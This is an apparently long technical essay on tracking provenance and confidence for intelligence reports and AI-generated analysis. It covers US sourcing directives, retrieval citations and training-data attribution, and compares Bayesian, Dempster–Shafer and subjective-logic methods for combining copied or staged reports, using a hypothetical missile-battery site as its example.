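A signed STANAG 4774 label shows who labelled the data and how others must handle it, but not whether the data is correct or what chain of sources it came from. The binding method in STANAG 4778 isn't limited to confidentiality labels, so a service could also use it to attach a provenance graph or an Admiralty grade.

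Confidentiality labels also affect what an AI system leaves out. Suppose a coalition officer asks about Site K, and the search program withholds a report that only Americans may read. The answer will give a distorted picture even though it lists its sources accurately. A good tag would record that a filter removed something, though sometimes the report's existence is also secret.

### From a document to a sentence

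A retrieval system normally cuts documents into passages, stores them in an index and puts the best matches into the model's input. It needs to store each passage with the document's identifier, version and date, and with the passage's position in the text. The position matters because cutting a document can change what a passage means. If a report on Site K reads "The battery stood here for most of the spring. It left in May," and the cut falls between the two sentences, the search may return only the first. A reader who has the position can find the second in the document.

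If the system also logs the search and its results, the identifiers prove which passages the model received, or "use" in PROV's terms. A citation in the answer, usually a document identifier attached to a sentence, is a stronger claim of "derivation", meaning that the sentence was based on that document.

Software can produce these citations in two main ways. The model can write them as it goes, but it predicts each identifier like the rest of its text, so it may attach the wrong one. Or a second program can search for passages that match each sentence of the finished answer, though it may find support for a sentence that the model drew from its training. Some systems also require an exact quotation, which ordinary software can check against the document. A person or another model must still judge whether the quotation supports the claim.

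The purpose of a citation determines whether it has to show how the model actually reached its answer. If a planner wants to know whether there is a battery at Site K, a passage that supports the claim is enough, even if the model didn't use it. But an investigator who wants to know why a chatbot wrote "nuclear components" needs to see what actually led the model to write it, and could be misled by a supporting passage that someone found later.

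One way to test the route is to remove a document from the input and run the model again. If the claim disappears, the document probably mattered. But suppose the Site K answer mentions radio traffic about a battery, and both the transcript and the post contain that detail. Removing either one may not change the answer, because the other still supplies the detail, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that neither had any effect. Removing documents in different combinations avoids this mistake but takes many more runs.

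### Logging the model

The record should also include the model's exact version and settings, the user's prompt, any standing instructions from the operator, the passages the model received and its full answer. A product name isn't enough, because a company can change the underlying model without changing the name.

Such a log shows what software ran and on what input, provided nobody has edited it. Services can guard against edits with signatures or storage that doesn't allow changes. The log should also include the answer, because another run may not reproduce it. Most systems choose each token partly at random, and the supplier may have withdrawn the old version.

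### What US rules require

ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206, January 2015) covers types of finished assessment that agencies have placed on a central list. An analyst must add a numbered endnote whenever the text cites a source directly, or when a judgment or confidence level depends on one. The endnote gives the originator, the date and an identifier precise enough to retrieve the source. It should cite the most original source that presents the information in a usable form, so an assessment of Site K should cite the transcript rather than a summary of it.

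The directive also calls for source descriptors, which are short notes on what affects a source's quality. They can cover its access, its motives, the age of its information and possible "denial and deception", meaning an adversary's efforts to hide information or mislead. For intelligence sources, the analyst must take the descriptor from the source document and give a reason for any substantial change. A statement about the sources as a group, including which ones meaningfully corroborate each other, is only "strongly encouraged". That statement would be the natural place to warn that the Site K post may be a copy, so it is unfortunate that analysts are allowed to leave it out.

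If a crisis or a unit-level military operation leaves no time for full sourcing, analysts may also send out a product without it and reissue the product fully sourced within 30 days. An officer deciding whether to board a ship that night would have to decide before the endnotes arrived.

A supplementary standard, ICS 206-01, covers public and commercial material. ODNI issued the current version on 2 December 2024, replacing a 2017 version that Federal News Network describes as non-public. According to Pangea Research, whose guide quotes the standard at length, the 2017 version did not mention AI, while the new one requires analysts to cite AI tools in enough detail for readers to judge the output. A checklist in Zubic's *ICS 206–01* includes the tool's name, the model version and settings, the origin of the training data, and performance measures such as precision (how many of the items it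 flags are right) and recall (how many of the real items it finds). In GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*, ODNI adviser Chris Rasmussen says analysts can now cite AI inferences and scores along with how the tool determined them. MeriTalk reports that, under the standard, agencies should also limit the sharing of "unevaluated" open-source data.

Pangea Research compares an AI tool under these rules to a human source, likening the tool's training data to the source's access and its accuracy rate to the source's reliability. The comparison suits a program that picks out launchers in satellite images, because its accuracy is measurable. It suits a chatbot less well, because a chatbot has no single accuracy rate and an endnote naming only the chatbot would hide the documents it drew on. It is better to cite those documents as sources and record the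 chatbot as a step between them and the claim, in keeping with ICD 206's preference for the most original source.

ODNI's broader directive, *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), followed in January 2025. It requires agencies to keep data traceable from AI inputs to outputs "to the maximum extent practicable", and to tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data, unless operational or security reasons prevent it. It also provides for a central register of AI models. But the directive exempts free public AI tools from nearly all of this if the agency hasn't modified them and uses them lawfully on the same terms as the public, so the traceability rule doesn't cover some of the tools that agencies are least able to inspect. An analyst who used an exempt tool for a listed product would presumably still have to cite it under ICS 206-01.

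The sourcing rules themselves seem not to have changed since. The Federation of American Scientists' list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still gave the 2015 and 2024 dates in July 2026. ODNI's official list, also titled *Intelligence Community Directives*, carried a notice in April 2026 that intelligence policies were under review for compliance with executive direction, so the rules may be revised.

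Agencies are still working out how to apply the rules. In April 2026 the CIA disclosed that it had used AI to create an intelligence report without human involvement, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). Michael Ellis, the agency's deputy director, has said that analysts are experimenting with ways to validate and cite AI-enabled insights, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*. SC Media's *Finished intelligence without the tradecraft* explains that this is urgent because a reviewer can ask a human writer which source supports a sentence, but may have nobody to ask when a program wrote it. The software therefore has to record which sources support each sentence as it writes.

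### Where the chain breaks

A claim most often loses its link to its source when someone copies text from one window into another. The pasted text usually lacks the original's document identifier, label or signature. A program may still find the original by searching for the exact words, but that search will often fail once a chatbot has rephrased them. The ship report went through two such steps.

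Provenance is lost more slowly when programs summarise other summaries. Suppose a program summarises 20 reports and links the summary to all of them, and another program then combines ten such summaries into a briefing. Every sentence in the briefing now leads back to 200 reports. These links are accurate but almost useless, because nobody will check 200 documents to verify one sentence. Doubt can also disappear. "Vehicles that may be launchers" becomes "possible launchers" and then "launchers", even though each writer has cited the previous text correctly. Linking each sentence to the specific sentences it is based on keeps the number of sources small enough to check and makes lost doubt easier to spot.

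Uploading a picture to an online platform can also break its provenance record, because many sites compress the file and strip out its metadata, including any Content Credentials. A signature over the original file no longer matches the new one, even if the scene looks identical. A screenshot has the same effect. The C2PA standard offers a partial repair. Software hides a watermark in the picture or computes a fingerprint of its appearance, then uses either one to look up the original record in a database. This works only if somebody stored the record and the watermark or fingerprint survived the changes. An adversary can also strip the credential to hide a picture's history, and the result will look like an ordinary upload.

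Commercial data companies process data in ways that the analyst may never see. A company might collect the Site K post, attach a location that its software has guessed, and sell the result as part of a feed. Pangea Research notes that ICS 206-01 tells analysts to state who created the original data, where it is hosted and what the provider changed. But analysts can only state these details if the provider discloses them. If two companies resell the same post, it may look like two reports from separate sources.

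Some sources also change or disappear. ICD 206 requires agencies to keep a record of such sources, including web posts and chat transcripts, for at least one year. If a product has a stated period of validity, agencies must keep the record for that period or for five years, whichever is shorter. Investigators who reopen a case after that may be unable to retrieve a source cited in an endnote.

Other breaks are deliberate, because a full provenance tag could expose an informant or reveal which radio links a service can intercept. ICD 206 directs agencies to remove sourcing before they publish a product, and to modify or remove it in versions for readers with lower clearance. Those readers may then see two reports, each from "a source with direct access", and not know that both came from the same person.

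The directive does let a downgraded version keep an unclassified identifier after the other details are removed. A reader who saw the same identifier in two endnotes could tell that one document had been counted twice, but couldn't tell whether two different documents came from the same informant. To find that out, someone with access to the full graph would have to check for common ancestors and pass on only the result. The result would still disclose something, but far less than the informant's name.

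### Knowledge from training

A language model can also state things that were in none of the documents it received. Training adjusts the same internal numbers for every text, and no part of the model stores the source of each fact. If a model adds that a battery of this type usually has six launchers, the tag may have no document to name. The model can give a reference if asked, but it generates the reference the same way as any other text and may invent it.

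Researchers have tried to recover the missing link between an answer and its source from outside the model. The simplest method searches the training data for passages that match the answer. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, does this within seconds across trillions of tokens. It works because the institute publishes the training data of its OLMo models. A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the model learned them from that passage. The search also misses sources that state the same fact in different words.

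Influence functions are a more ambitious method. They estimate how the probability of an answer would change if one training document had counted slightly more:

influence of document d ≈ −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(d)

Here L(d) is the model's error in predicting document d, and f is the logarithm of the probability the model gives the answer. ∇ measures how a quantity changes when each of the model's internal numbers changes slightly, and H describes how the total training error curves around the current values of those numbers. The product −H⁻¹∇L(d) estimates how the numbers would have shifted if document d had carried extra weight in training, and multiplying it by ∇f converts that shift into a change in f. A large positive result means the document made the model more likely to give the answer.

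For a model with billions of internal numbers, H is far too large to calculate exactly, so researchers approximate it. In 2023 a team at Anthropic applied the method to models with up to 52 billion internal numbers. The influence on an answer was usually spread over many documents, and in larger models the most influential ones often shared the answer's theme but not its wording. This is useful for studying how models learn, but an endnote has to cite a document that a reader can open to check the claim, and the most influential document may not contain it.

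The most direct check would be to remove a document, retrain the model and compare the answers. For a large model, this costs too much to do for each claim, and removing one document will change nothing if a thousand other pages repeat the same fact. All of these methods also need the training data, which most commercial suppliers do not share.

ICD 505 already has a rule for the same problem in classification marking. If an AI system could reveal classified data that it has been exposed to, its output normally takes the highest classification and the tightest restrictions of all that data, though staff may apply other markings where the guidance justifies it. The rule doesn't require anyone to find out which data shaped the output, so a harmless sentence can be given the classification of documents that had nothing to do with it.

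A more precise provenance tag would mark each sentence that has no supporting passage as "model, no document" and give the model's version. The figure of six launchers would carry that mark until an analyst found a manual or report that confirmed it. The tag should then list that document as support found afterwards, because the document wouldn't show where the model got the number.

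## Combining reports when some may be copied or planted

Three reports support the claim that there is a battery at Site K, and the confidence tag needs a single probability. The standard way to get one is Bayes' rule, which shows how far new evidence should move an earlier estimate. The rule is simplest in odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

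odds after a report = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting the report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) describes it as a natural measure of how informative evidence is. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the claim is true, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. A ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged, even if every word of the report is true. For example, if ordinary and spying freighters both carry honest cargo manifests, an honest manifest has a ratio close to 1 for the claim that a freighter is spying.

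Suppose the enemy has one battery in the area and five equally suitable places to put it. Before any report, the probability that the battery is at Site K is 20%, so the odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The table gives invented figures for the three reports.

| Report | Probability if the battery is there | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite image | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 |
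| Radio intercept | 0.6 | 0.15 | 4 |
| Social-media post | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 |

The combined odds are 0.25 × 8 × 4 × 3 = 24. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability, which is 24/25, or 96%.

### Counting a copy as a witness

That multiplication is valid only if the reports are independent given whether the battery is there, meaning that a mistake in one doesn't make a mistake in another more likely. A copy fails this test. If whoever wrote the post overheard the radio conversation and would have repeated it whether or not it was true, the post adds nothing to the intercept. Its ratio is then 1, so the odds fall to 8 and the probability is 89%.

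The drop from 96% to 89% nearly triples the chance that the battery is somewhere else, from 4% to 11%. The error also grows with every repost. If five accounts repeat the remark and a program treats each one as a new witness with a ratio of 3, the probability rises above 99.9%, although nobody has learned anything new since the intercept.

The analyst only suspects that the post is a copy, and Bayes' rule can account for this uncertainty. Suppose the chance of copying is 50%, and an eavesdropper would post with probability 0.3 whether or not there was a battery. The probability of the post is 0.3 if the battery is there and 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2 if it is not. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.5, which makes the final probability of a battery 92%.

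The intercept's credibility grade of 2 already reflects its agreement with the image, so a program shouldn't turn that grade into a likelihood ratio and then multiply it by the image's ratio. The intercept's ratio should reflect only what the intercept adds by itself.

### Decoys

So far the calculation allows for noise but not deception. Suppose if the battery is elsewhere, there is a 30% chance that the enemy stages decoys and radio traffic at Site K that are indistinguishable from the real thing.

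If the battery is there, the image and the intercept both appear with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If it isn't there and nobody has staged anything, both appear only through two separate mistakes, with probability 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015. Staging raises the probability of seeing both at an empty site to 0.3 × 0.48 + 0.7 × 0.015 = 0.1545. This lowers the combined likelihood ratio from 32 to about 3.1 and the probability of a battery from 89% to 44%.

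The two reports now have three possible explanations: a real battery (44%), a staged scene (52%) or two unrelated mistakes (4%). Before the reports, the probability of a real battery at Site K was 20% and of a staged scene 24%. The reports have almost ruled out an undisturbed empty site, but the ratio of staged scene to battery is still 24 to 20. A sharper picture of launcher-shaped objects would therefore waste a satellite pass, because the planner needs evidence that distinguishes a launcher from an imitation.

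The same reasoning gives a general limit. Let d be the probability of staging if the battery is absent. Let p be the probability of receiving all the reports if the battery is there, and q the probability of receiving them all if it is absent and nobody has staged anything. Then

combined likelihood ratio = p / (d × p + (1 − d) × q)

Each further report makes q smaller, because more unrelated mistakes would have to happen together. But even if q fell to zero, d × p would remain in the denominator, so the ratio cannot exceed p / (d × p) = 1/d. With d at 30%, the limit is about 3.3, however many reports arrive through channels the enemy controls. Treating the post as a third report that the enemy could also stage raises the probability only from 44% to 45%.

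| Chance of staging if there is no battery (d) | Limit on the ratio (1/d) | Probability from image and intercept | Highest probability from any number of such reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 89% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 100 | 86% | 96% |
| 5% | 20 | 76% | 83% |
| 10% | 10 | 66% | 71% |
| 30% | 3.3 | 44% | 45% |
| 50% | 2 | 33% | 33% |

The limit doesn't apply to a report from a channel outside the enemy's control. Suppose an informant unknown to the enemy has seen the vehicles up close, and the informant's report has a likelihood ratio of 10 whether or not the enemy has staged the scene. The odds rise from 0.78 to 7.8, and the probability returns to about 89%.

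### How far the limit holds

The limit of 1/d assumes that decoys produce every sign as often as a real battery does, but most decoys have flaws. If each sign is only 80% as likely to appear from decoys as from a real battery, and the flaws are independent, decoys are about a third as likely as a battery to produce five signs together. The limit then rises from 3.3 to about 10, and it keeps rising as signs accumulate. Collecting more observations therefore helps against sloppy deception, but only if they test different features. For example, more overhead photographs won't expose an inflatable launcher that looks right from above.

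Decoys can also be more visible than real batteries, so analysts are sometimes right to suspect a picture that seems too good to be true. A real crew hides its battery and keeps its radio quiet, but a decoy works only if someone sees it. If staging produces the image with probability 0.95 and the intercept with probability 0.9, the Site K figure falls from 44% to 31%. If the chance of staging were above about 55%, the two reports would count *against* a battery.

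The value of d is the weakest part of the calculation. Past frequencies are a poor guide to it because the enemy chooses it and can stage more scenes wherever analysts have stopped checking for them. An analyst who can't decide between 10% and 50% can use the average, 30%, because d enters the formula for a single site linearly. Leaving d out amounts to guessing that it is zero, and in the table even a 5% chance of staging lowers the estimate from 89% to 76%.

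The outside channel may also be less secure than it seems. Suppose the informant would report the battery with probability 0.5 if it were there and 0.05 if it were not, which gives the ratio of 10. If there is a 20% chance that an enemy who stages the scene has also deceived the informant, the final probability falls from 89% to 74%.

There is also a limit to how far repeated reports can lower a probability, and this limit matters more to an aircrew. If the enemy has a 30% chance of hiding a battery at Site K so well that the site looks completely empty, no number of empty images can lower the probability of a battery there below 7%. A planner who treats the tenth empty image as ten times better than the first is overlooking the risk of a well-hidden battery, which the images cannot measure.

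The same reports have now led to 96%, 89% and 44%, with only the assumptions about who copied whom and who controlled the channels changing. A program that receives the text of the reports without that information has no basis for choosing among the three figures, so a sound confidence tag depends on the provenance tag. The provenance graph also needs an entry for each channel showing whether the enemy could have put material into it, which most graphs omit.

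### Sources of unknown reliability

The Site K figures depend on knowing how often a speaker like the one on the radio is right. In practice that is uncertain too, so some Bayesian models treat reliability as a second unknown. Hahn and colleagues describe a network in which a report depends on both whether a claim is true and how reliable its source is.

*The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) explains a version by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in which a reliable source reports the truth and an unreliable one answers as if tossing a coin. Suppose the radio speaker has a 60% chance of being reliable. If there is a battery, the speaker mentions it with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If there isn't, the probability is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The ratio of the two probabilities is 4, as in the table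 of reports.

The remark also changes the estimate of the speaker's reliability. If the battery had a probability of 20% before the remark, the claim was unexpected, and the probability that the speaker is reliable falls from 60% to about 38%. If the image had already raised the battery's probability to 67%, the same remark would raise the probability that the speaker is reliable from 60% to 67%. Collins and colleagues found in experiments that people, without prompting, trust a source less after it makes an unexpected claim.

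Such a model can learn how reliable new sources are from what they report, which a fixed letter grade cannot do. But a program must estimate a source's reliability and the truth of its report in one calculation. Suppose an image supports a speaker's remark. If the program stores the speaker's improved reliability and then uses it to reweigh the same remark, it counts the image twice. A staged image would also increase trust in a planted speaker.

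Separate sources are usually preferred, but under this model two reports from one source can be stronger evidence than one report from each of two sources. Suppose each speaker has only a 10% chance of being reliable, and unreliable speakers mention a battery 20% of the time. If two different speakers each mention one, the combined likelihood ratio is 2.4. If one speaker mentions it on two occasions, the ratio is 3.8, because someone talking at random would rarely name the same thing twice. This result assumes that unreliable speakers choose what to say afresh each time. An operator reading from an enemy script will repeat the claim on every occasion, so the result gives no reason to prefer repeated reports from one source during a deception.

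The coin represents noise, whereas a claim from someone we take for a liar makes the opposite more likely, as Hahn and colleagues point out. A related model by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere allows for sources that are wrong more often than chance. Neither model specifies which claim an enemy most wants people to believe, so the user still has to supply that.

### Dempster–Shafer belief functions

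Bayes' rule requires a starting probability even when nobody has grounds for one. Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster began in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer developed in a 1976 book, removes that requirement. It distributes a total "mass" of 1 over sets of possibilities, so evidence can support "A or B" without dividing its support between A and B. *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, by Dezert, Tchamova and Han, defines *belief* in a claim as the total mass on sets that guarantee it, and *plausibility* as the total mass on sets that leave it possible. Many users read the two as lower and upper bounds on a probability.

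Assigning mass to sets of possibilities works well for decoys. Suppose Site K holds a battery, decoys or nothing. An analyst who can't tell a battery from decoys in the image might put 0.8 on "battery or decoys" and leave 0.2 on all three possibilities. The intercept might get 0.6 and 0.4 for the same two sets. Dempster's rule multiplies each mass in one report by each mass in the other and assigns the product to the possibilities that the two sets share. The result is 0.92 on "battery or decoys" and 0.08 on all three.

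Belief that something is there is therefore 92%. Belief in a battery is 0 and its plausibility is 100%. If the informant's report then puts 0.7 on "battery" alone, belief in a battery rises to 70%. This method doesn't require a guess about the enemy's staging habits, and the tag shows which question the first two reports left open. But after those two reports, the range for a battery is 0 to 100%, which doesn't help a planner decide whether to send aircraft. Bayes' rule gave 44% at that point because it used a prior and a value for d.

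The rule is no better at detecting copies. It assumes that its inputs are independent and reliable, two conditions that Daniel, a Czech computer scientist, says people often misunderstand when combining belief functions. Entering the intercept twice raises the mass on "battery or decoys" from 0.6 to 0.84. *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* generalises the rule so that the user can specify how the masses of two sources occur together, with independence as one special case. With this version, the combined mass stays at 0.6 if the post always matches the intercept. The analyst still has to use the provenance graph to find out that they match.

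Dezert and colleagues also deny that Dempster's rule generalises Bayes' rule, because the two disagree whenever the prior is informative. At Site K, two analysts both start at 20%. One sees only the image and reaches 67%, and the other sees only the intercept and reaches 50%. Bayes' rule, applied to both reports, gives 89%. Dempster's rule, applied to the analysts' two conclusions, gives 67% because it counts the 20% prior twice. Analysts can avoid this double counting, in any method that combines reports by multiplication, by exchanging evidence instead of conclusions.

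### Zadeh's two doctors

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh raised the best-known objection to Dempster's rule in 1979. In his example, two equally reliable doctors examine a patient. One gives 90% to meningitis and 10% to a brain tumour, and the other gives 90% to concussion and 10% to a tumour. Only the tumour receives mass from both doctors, and its combined mass is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The other 0.99 goes to contradictory pairs, such as meningitis with concussion. Dempster's rule discards the contradictions and scales up what is left, so the tumour ends up with a mass of 1, which means certainty, even though both doctors thought it unlikely. The result would be the same if each doctor had given the tumour only one chance in a million.

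Bayes' rule gives the same certainty in this example if the three diagnoses start out equally likely and the doctors' figures are treated as likelihoods. This happens because each doctor assigned zero to the other's preferred diagnosis, and no amount of contrary evidence can raise it above zero.

One repair is to hold back some mass in case a doctor is wrong. If each doctor moves 10% from the main diagnosis to "any of the three", the tumour gets 15% and meningitis and concussion get 40% each. But if each moves only 1%, the tumour still gets 40%. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* rejects the claim that discounting solves every problem, and argues that no theory tells users beforehand when they can trust the rule's result. The figures above partly support this, because discounting removes the absurd certainty but makes the answer depend on a small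 reserve that nobody can measure accurately.

Rolf Haenni argued in 2005 that Zadeh's model of the problem was at fault. R Project's *Zadeh Example*, a guide to a statistics package, follows Haenni and reworks the case with 99% and 1% in place of 90% and 10%. Since neither doctor considered the other's main diagnosis, the guide gives each doctor a separate list of two diseases and assumes that the patient has what one doctor *or* the other diagnosed. Meningitis and concussion then get 49.5% each and the tumour about 1%. *DSmT*, a paper that promotes a rival theory, replies that Haenni solved a modified example and left the original unsolved.

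That is true, but the change shows that the dispute is about how reliable to assume the sources are. Dempster's rule assumes that both are right, while the reworked version assumes only that at least one is. The stronger assumption might be justified for two honest doctors, but it usually isn't for two reports from a battlefield with decoys on it.

Zadeh went further and proposed forbidding some combinations altogether. Zadeh and Ralescu (2013), in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, picture a table with a row for each individual and a column for each source. Two sources are combinable only if some such table fits both sets of figures and the two entries in every row overlap. The doctors fail this test because the second never writes anything compatible with "meningitis". The test is strict enough that it would also stop an analyst from combining a 60% estimate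 of a battery with a 70% one, since in a table of 100 rows, 70 entries of "battery" in one column can't match 60 in the other. Yen (2013), in *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, treats the masses as conditional distributions and finds that Zadeh's restriction doesn't apply to Dempster's rule in that model. Yen's approach is closer to how intelligence analysts work, because they expect two partial sources to give different figures.

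Other researchers kept the theory and changed what happens to the contradictory mass. The table applies their rules to the example of the doctors with 90% and 10%. *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* gives the results for Smets, Yager and Dubois–Prade, and the rest come from Dezert and colleagues.

| Rule | Where the contradictory mass goes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | Nowhere; the rule scales up the remainder | Tumour 100% |
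| Smets | To "none of these" | Tumour 1%, none of these 99% |
| Yager | To "any of the three" | Tumour 1%, any of the three 99% |
| Dubois–Prade | To "one or the other" for each clash | Meningitis or concussion 81%, meningitis or tumour 9%, concussion or tumour 9%, tumour 1% |
| PCR6 | Back to the diagnoses that clashed, in proportion | Meningitis and concussion 48.6% each, tumour 2.8% |
| Averaging | The rule ignores clashes | Meningitis and concussion 45% each, tumour 10% |

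Smets's rule is useful for military tags because a mass of 99% on "none of these" is a warning that the sources contradict each other or that the list of possibilities is incomplete. A missing possibility could well be a deception. Dempster's rule removes this warning from the result, so software that uses it should at least report the amount of conflict separately. *A Protocol for Selecting a Rule of Combination for Fusion* (El-Mahassni, 2019) uses a cyber security example to show that results vary with the rule, and gives analysts a procedure for choosing one based on their assumptions, including whether they know the full set of outcomes. Analysts should choose the rule before seeing the results, because someone who tries several and then picks one can get almost any answer.

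Dezert and colleagues tried to test Dempster's rule with an electrical circuit. They set one half to send nine times as much current through lamp A as through lamp C, and the other half to do the same with lamps B and C. With both halves on, A and B each took about 45% of the current and C about 10%, and the team concluded that nature does not follow Dempster's rule. But currents in a circuit like this one add up, so the result had to be close to an average, and it has no bearing on how much anyone should believe two witnesses. Averaging also has a serious fault as a way to combine evidence, because two independent reports that each justify 80% confidence average to 80%, so their agreement does not raise confidence.

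In their low-conflict example, the first source gives some mass to A and the rest to "A or B". The second divides its mass between "A or B", C, and "any of the three". Dempster's rule returns the first source's figures unchanged, whatever figures the second gives, because the first source has ruled out C and the second can't tell A from B. But the second source's support for C was also evidence that the first might be wrong, and the rule discards that evidence.

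### Subjective logic

Subjective logic, which the computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed, combines ideas from Bayes and Dempster–Shafer. Icard (2024), in *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence*, reviews its use for grading reports. An "opinion" contains belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1, and a base rate, which is the probability to assume without any evidence. These give

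probability = belief + base rate × uncertainty

In subjective logic, with a base rate of 50%, an opinion of 0.5 belief, 0.3 disbelief and 0.2 uncertainty gives a probability of 60%. An opinion of 0.2 belief, no disbelief and 0.8 uncertainty gives the same probability but rests on much less evidence. An ordinary probability would not show this difference. Subjective logic therefore expresses numerically part of what intelligence services call analytic confidence.

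It also separates an unknown source from a bad one. In the usual conversion, a source with r true reports and s false ones gets a belief of r/(r + s + 2), a disbelief of s/(r + s + 2) and an uncertainty of 2/(r + s + 2). Eight true reports and two false ones give 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17, respectively. A source with no record, which would get an F in the Admiralty code, has an uncertainty of 1. A source with eight false reports and no true ones has a disbelief of 0.8. To *discount* a report, the program multiplies its belief and disbelief by the belief in its source and assigns the rest to uncertainty. To *fuse* independent opinions, it adds up the evidence behind them, which reduces uncertainty.

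That shrinking is dangerous when reports are copied or planted, because the uncertainty number measures how much evidence there is, and an enemy can manufacture evidence. Suppose the image of Site K gives 0.6 belief, 0.1 disbelief and 0.3 uncertainty, with a base rate of 20%. Fusing it with a copy of itself lowers uncertainty to 0.18. Fusing ten staged images with the same opinion would lower it to 0.04 and raise the probability to 83%, although the 1/d limit for the same site was 45%.

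An engineer can restore a lower limit on uncertainty by changing the order of the steps, so that the program first fuses all the reports the enemy could have staged and then discounts the group once. If the belief that the whole group is genuine is 0.7, uncertainty cannot fall below 0.3. Forming the group requires knowing which channels the enemy controls.

Icard objects that putting numbers on belief and uncertainty can reproduce the inconsistency human graders already show. This objection applies equally to Bayes and Dempster–Shafer. Icard also objects that the method uses the report's credibility to update the source's reliability, while officers use reliability to adjust credibility. This second objection is a fair point about how easily officers would accept the system, but not about whether its answers are right.

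### Adjusting credibility by reliability

Icard's own proposal ranks possible states of the world from 1, the most plausible, to 5, instead of using probabilities. The ranking starts from the report's credibility number, and the source's letter then shifts it. States in which the report is true improve by three ranks for an A, two for a B and one for a C. They worsen by one for a D and two for an E, and do not change for an F. States in which the report is false move the opposite way, and all ranks stay between 1 and 5. A credibility of 6 means that nobody can judge the content, so the letter alone sets the rank.

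In Icard's example, a source claims that a hostile country is building eight nuclear submarines. The officer has evidence that the country has received eight hulls and decided to buy reactors. The scenario in which both pieces of evidence and the claim are true starts at rank 1. If the source is rated D, that scenario drops to rank 2, while the one in which the evidence is true but the claim is false improves from rank 5 to rank 4.

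The method is quick, needs no invented percentages and gives credibility the larger role, as most officers do. It also sensibly treats F as no information instead of a bad grade. But it overrates the Site K image, which was B3, a plausible claim that no other report supported. The B improves the 3 by two ranks, to 1, which corresponds to "confirmed" in Icard's scheme, even though no second source has confirmed the claim. A4 also becomes 1, so when the source is completely reliable, the method cannot distinguish a doubtful report from a confirmed one.

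Another problem is that the E grade covers both liars and careless sources. If an E source is a liar, it makes sense to lower its claim by two ranks and raise the opposite claim by two. If the source is merely careless, the likelihood ratio is near 1, so the claim's rank should hardly change. Icard accepts that the sizes of the steps may seem arbitrary, and defends them by their fit with how officers judge reports. But agreement with human graders doesn't show that the steps are the right size.

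### Estimating uncertainty automatically

A paper in the IST-190 series of NATO's Information Systems Technology panel proposes automating the estimate, using source reliability, information credibility, the probability words in the text, and how recent the information is. Unlike Bayes' rule, this method doesn't require someone to supply a likelihood ratio for every message. It may be the only practical way for a headquarters that receives thousands of reports a day to give each one a starting value.

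But the four inputs overlap. Suppose an analyst writes "probably" because the source is right 70% of the time. A program that multiplies 0.7 for the word by 0.7 for the source gets 49%, which counts the same doubt twice. To avoid this, the program needs information about whose doubt the word expresses. If the source said "probably" to the analyst, the source's own doubt is separate from doubt about the source's reliability, and both should count.

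Whether a report is still current depends on its subject as well as its age. If a mobile battery has a 5% chance of leaving each day, the chance that it is still at Site K three weeks after a photograph is 34%, while a bridge photographed on the same day will almost certainly still be there. A program could set a different rate for each type of target, but a low rate for fixed sites would have given the wrong answer at Minab, where a site in the database had changed its use years before. The rate also assumes that the enemy doesn't time its moves to avoid being seen. A commander who knows when the satellite passes can leave as soon as it is out of sight, so an hour-old picture may be no more reliable than one from last week.

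## Getting a confidence estimate from a language model

The Site K calculations depend on someone having read the reports correctly, and language models now do some of that reading. Suppose an analyst gives a model the image report, the transcript and the post, and asks what is at Site K. The model answers "an air-defence battery". Software can derive a confidence tag for that answer from the model's word probabilities, a percentage the model writes, agreement among repeated answers, or the model's internal activity. Developers can also train a model to give better percentages.

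Researchers compare these methods on calibration and discrimination. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the share of answers that are right, so 0.10 means a gap of 10 percentage points. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect method and 0.5 for random guessing.

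### Probabilities of the output words

A model computes a probability for every token it writes, so the method that takes the least compute is to save those probabilities. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the probability of that exact wording is their product, 0.68. The product shrinks with every extra token, which makes long answers look doubtful, so researchers often use an average instead, such as the geometric mean, which is 0.88 here.

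Both figures can underestimate the chance that an answer is true. The model might split its probability between "air-defence battery", "SAM site" and "surface-to-air missile unit", so whichever wording it produces looks uncertain. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) points out that a wide spread of probability can come from different answers or just from different spellings of the same one.

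The bigger problem with chatbots is that their confidence figures are too high. A model trained only to predict text is often well calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. In those charts, the model's probabilities matched its accuracy well until OpenAI applied reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce outputs that earn a high score.

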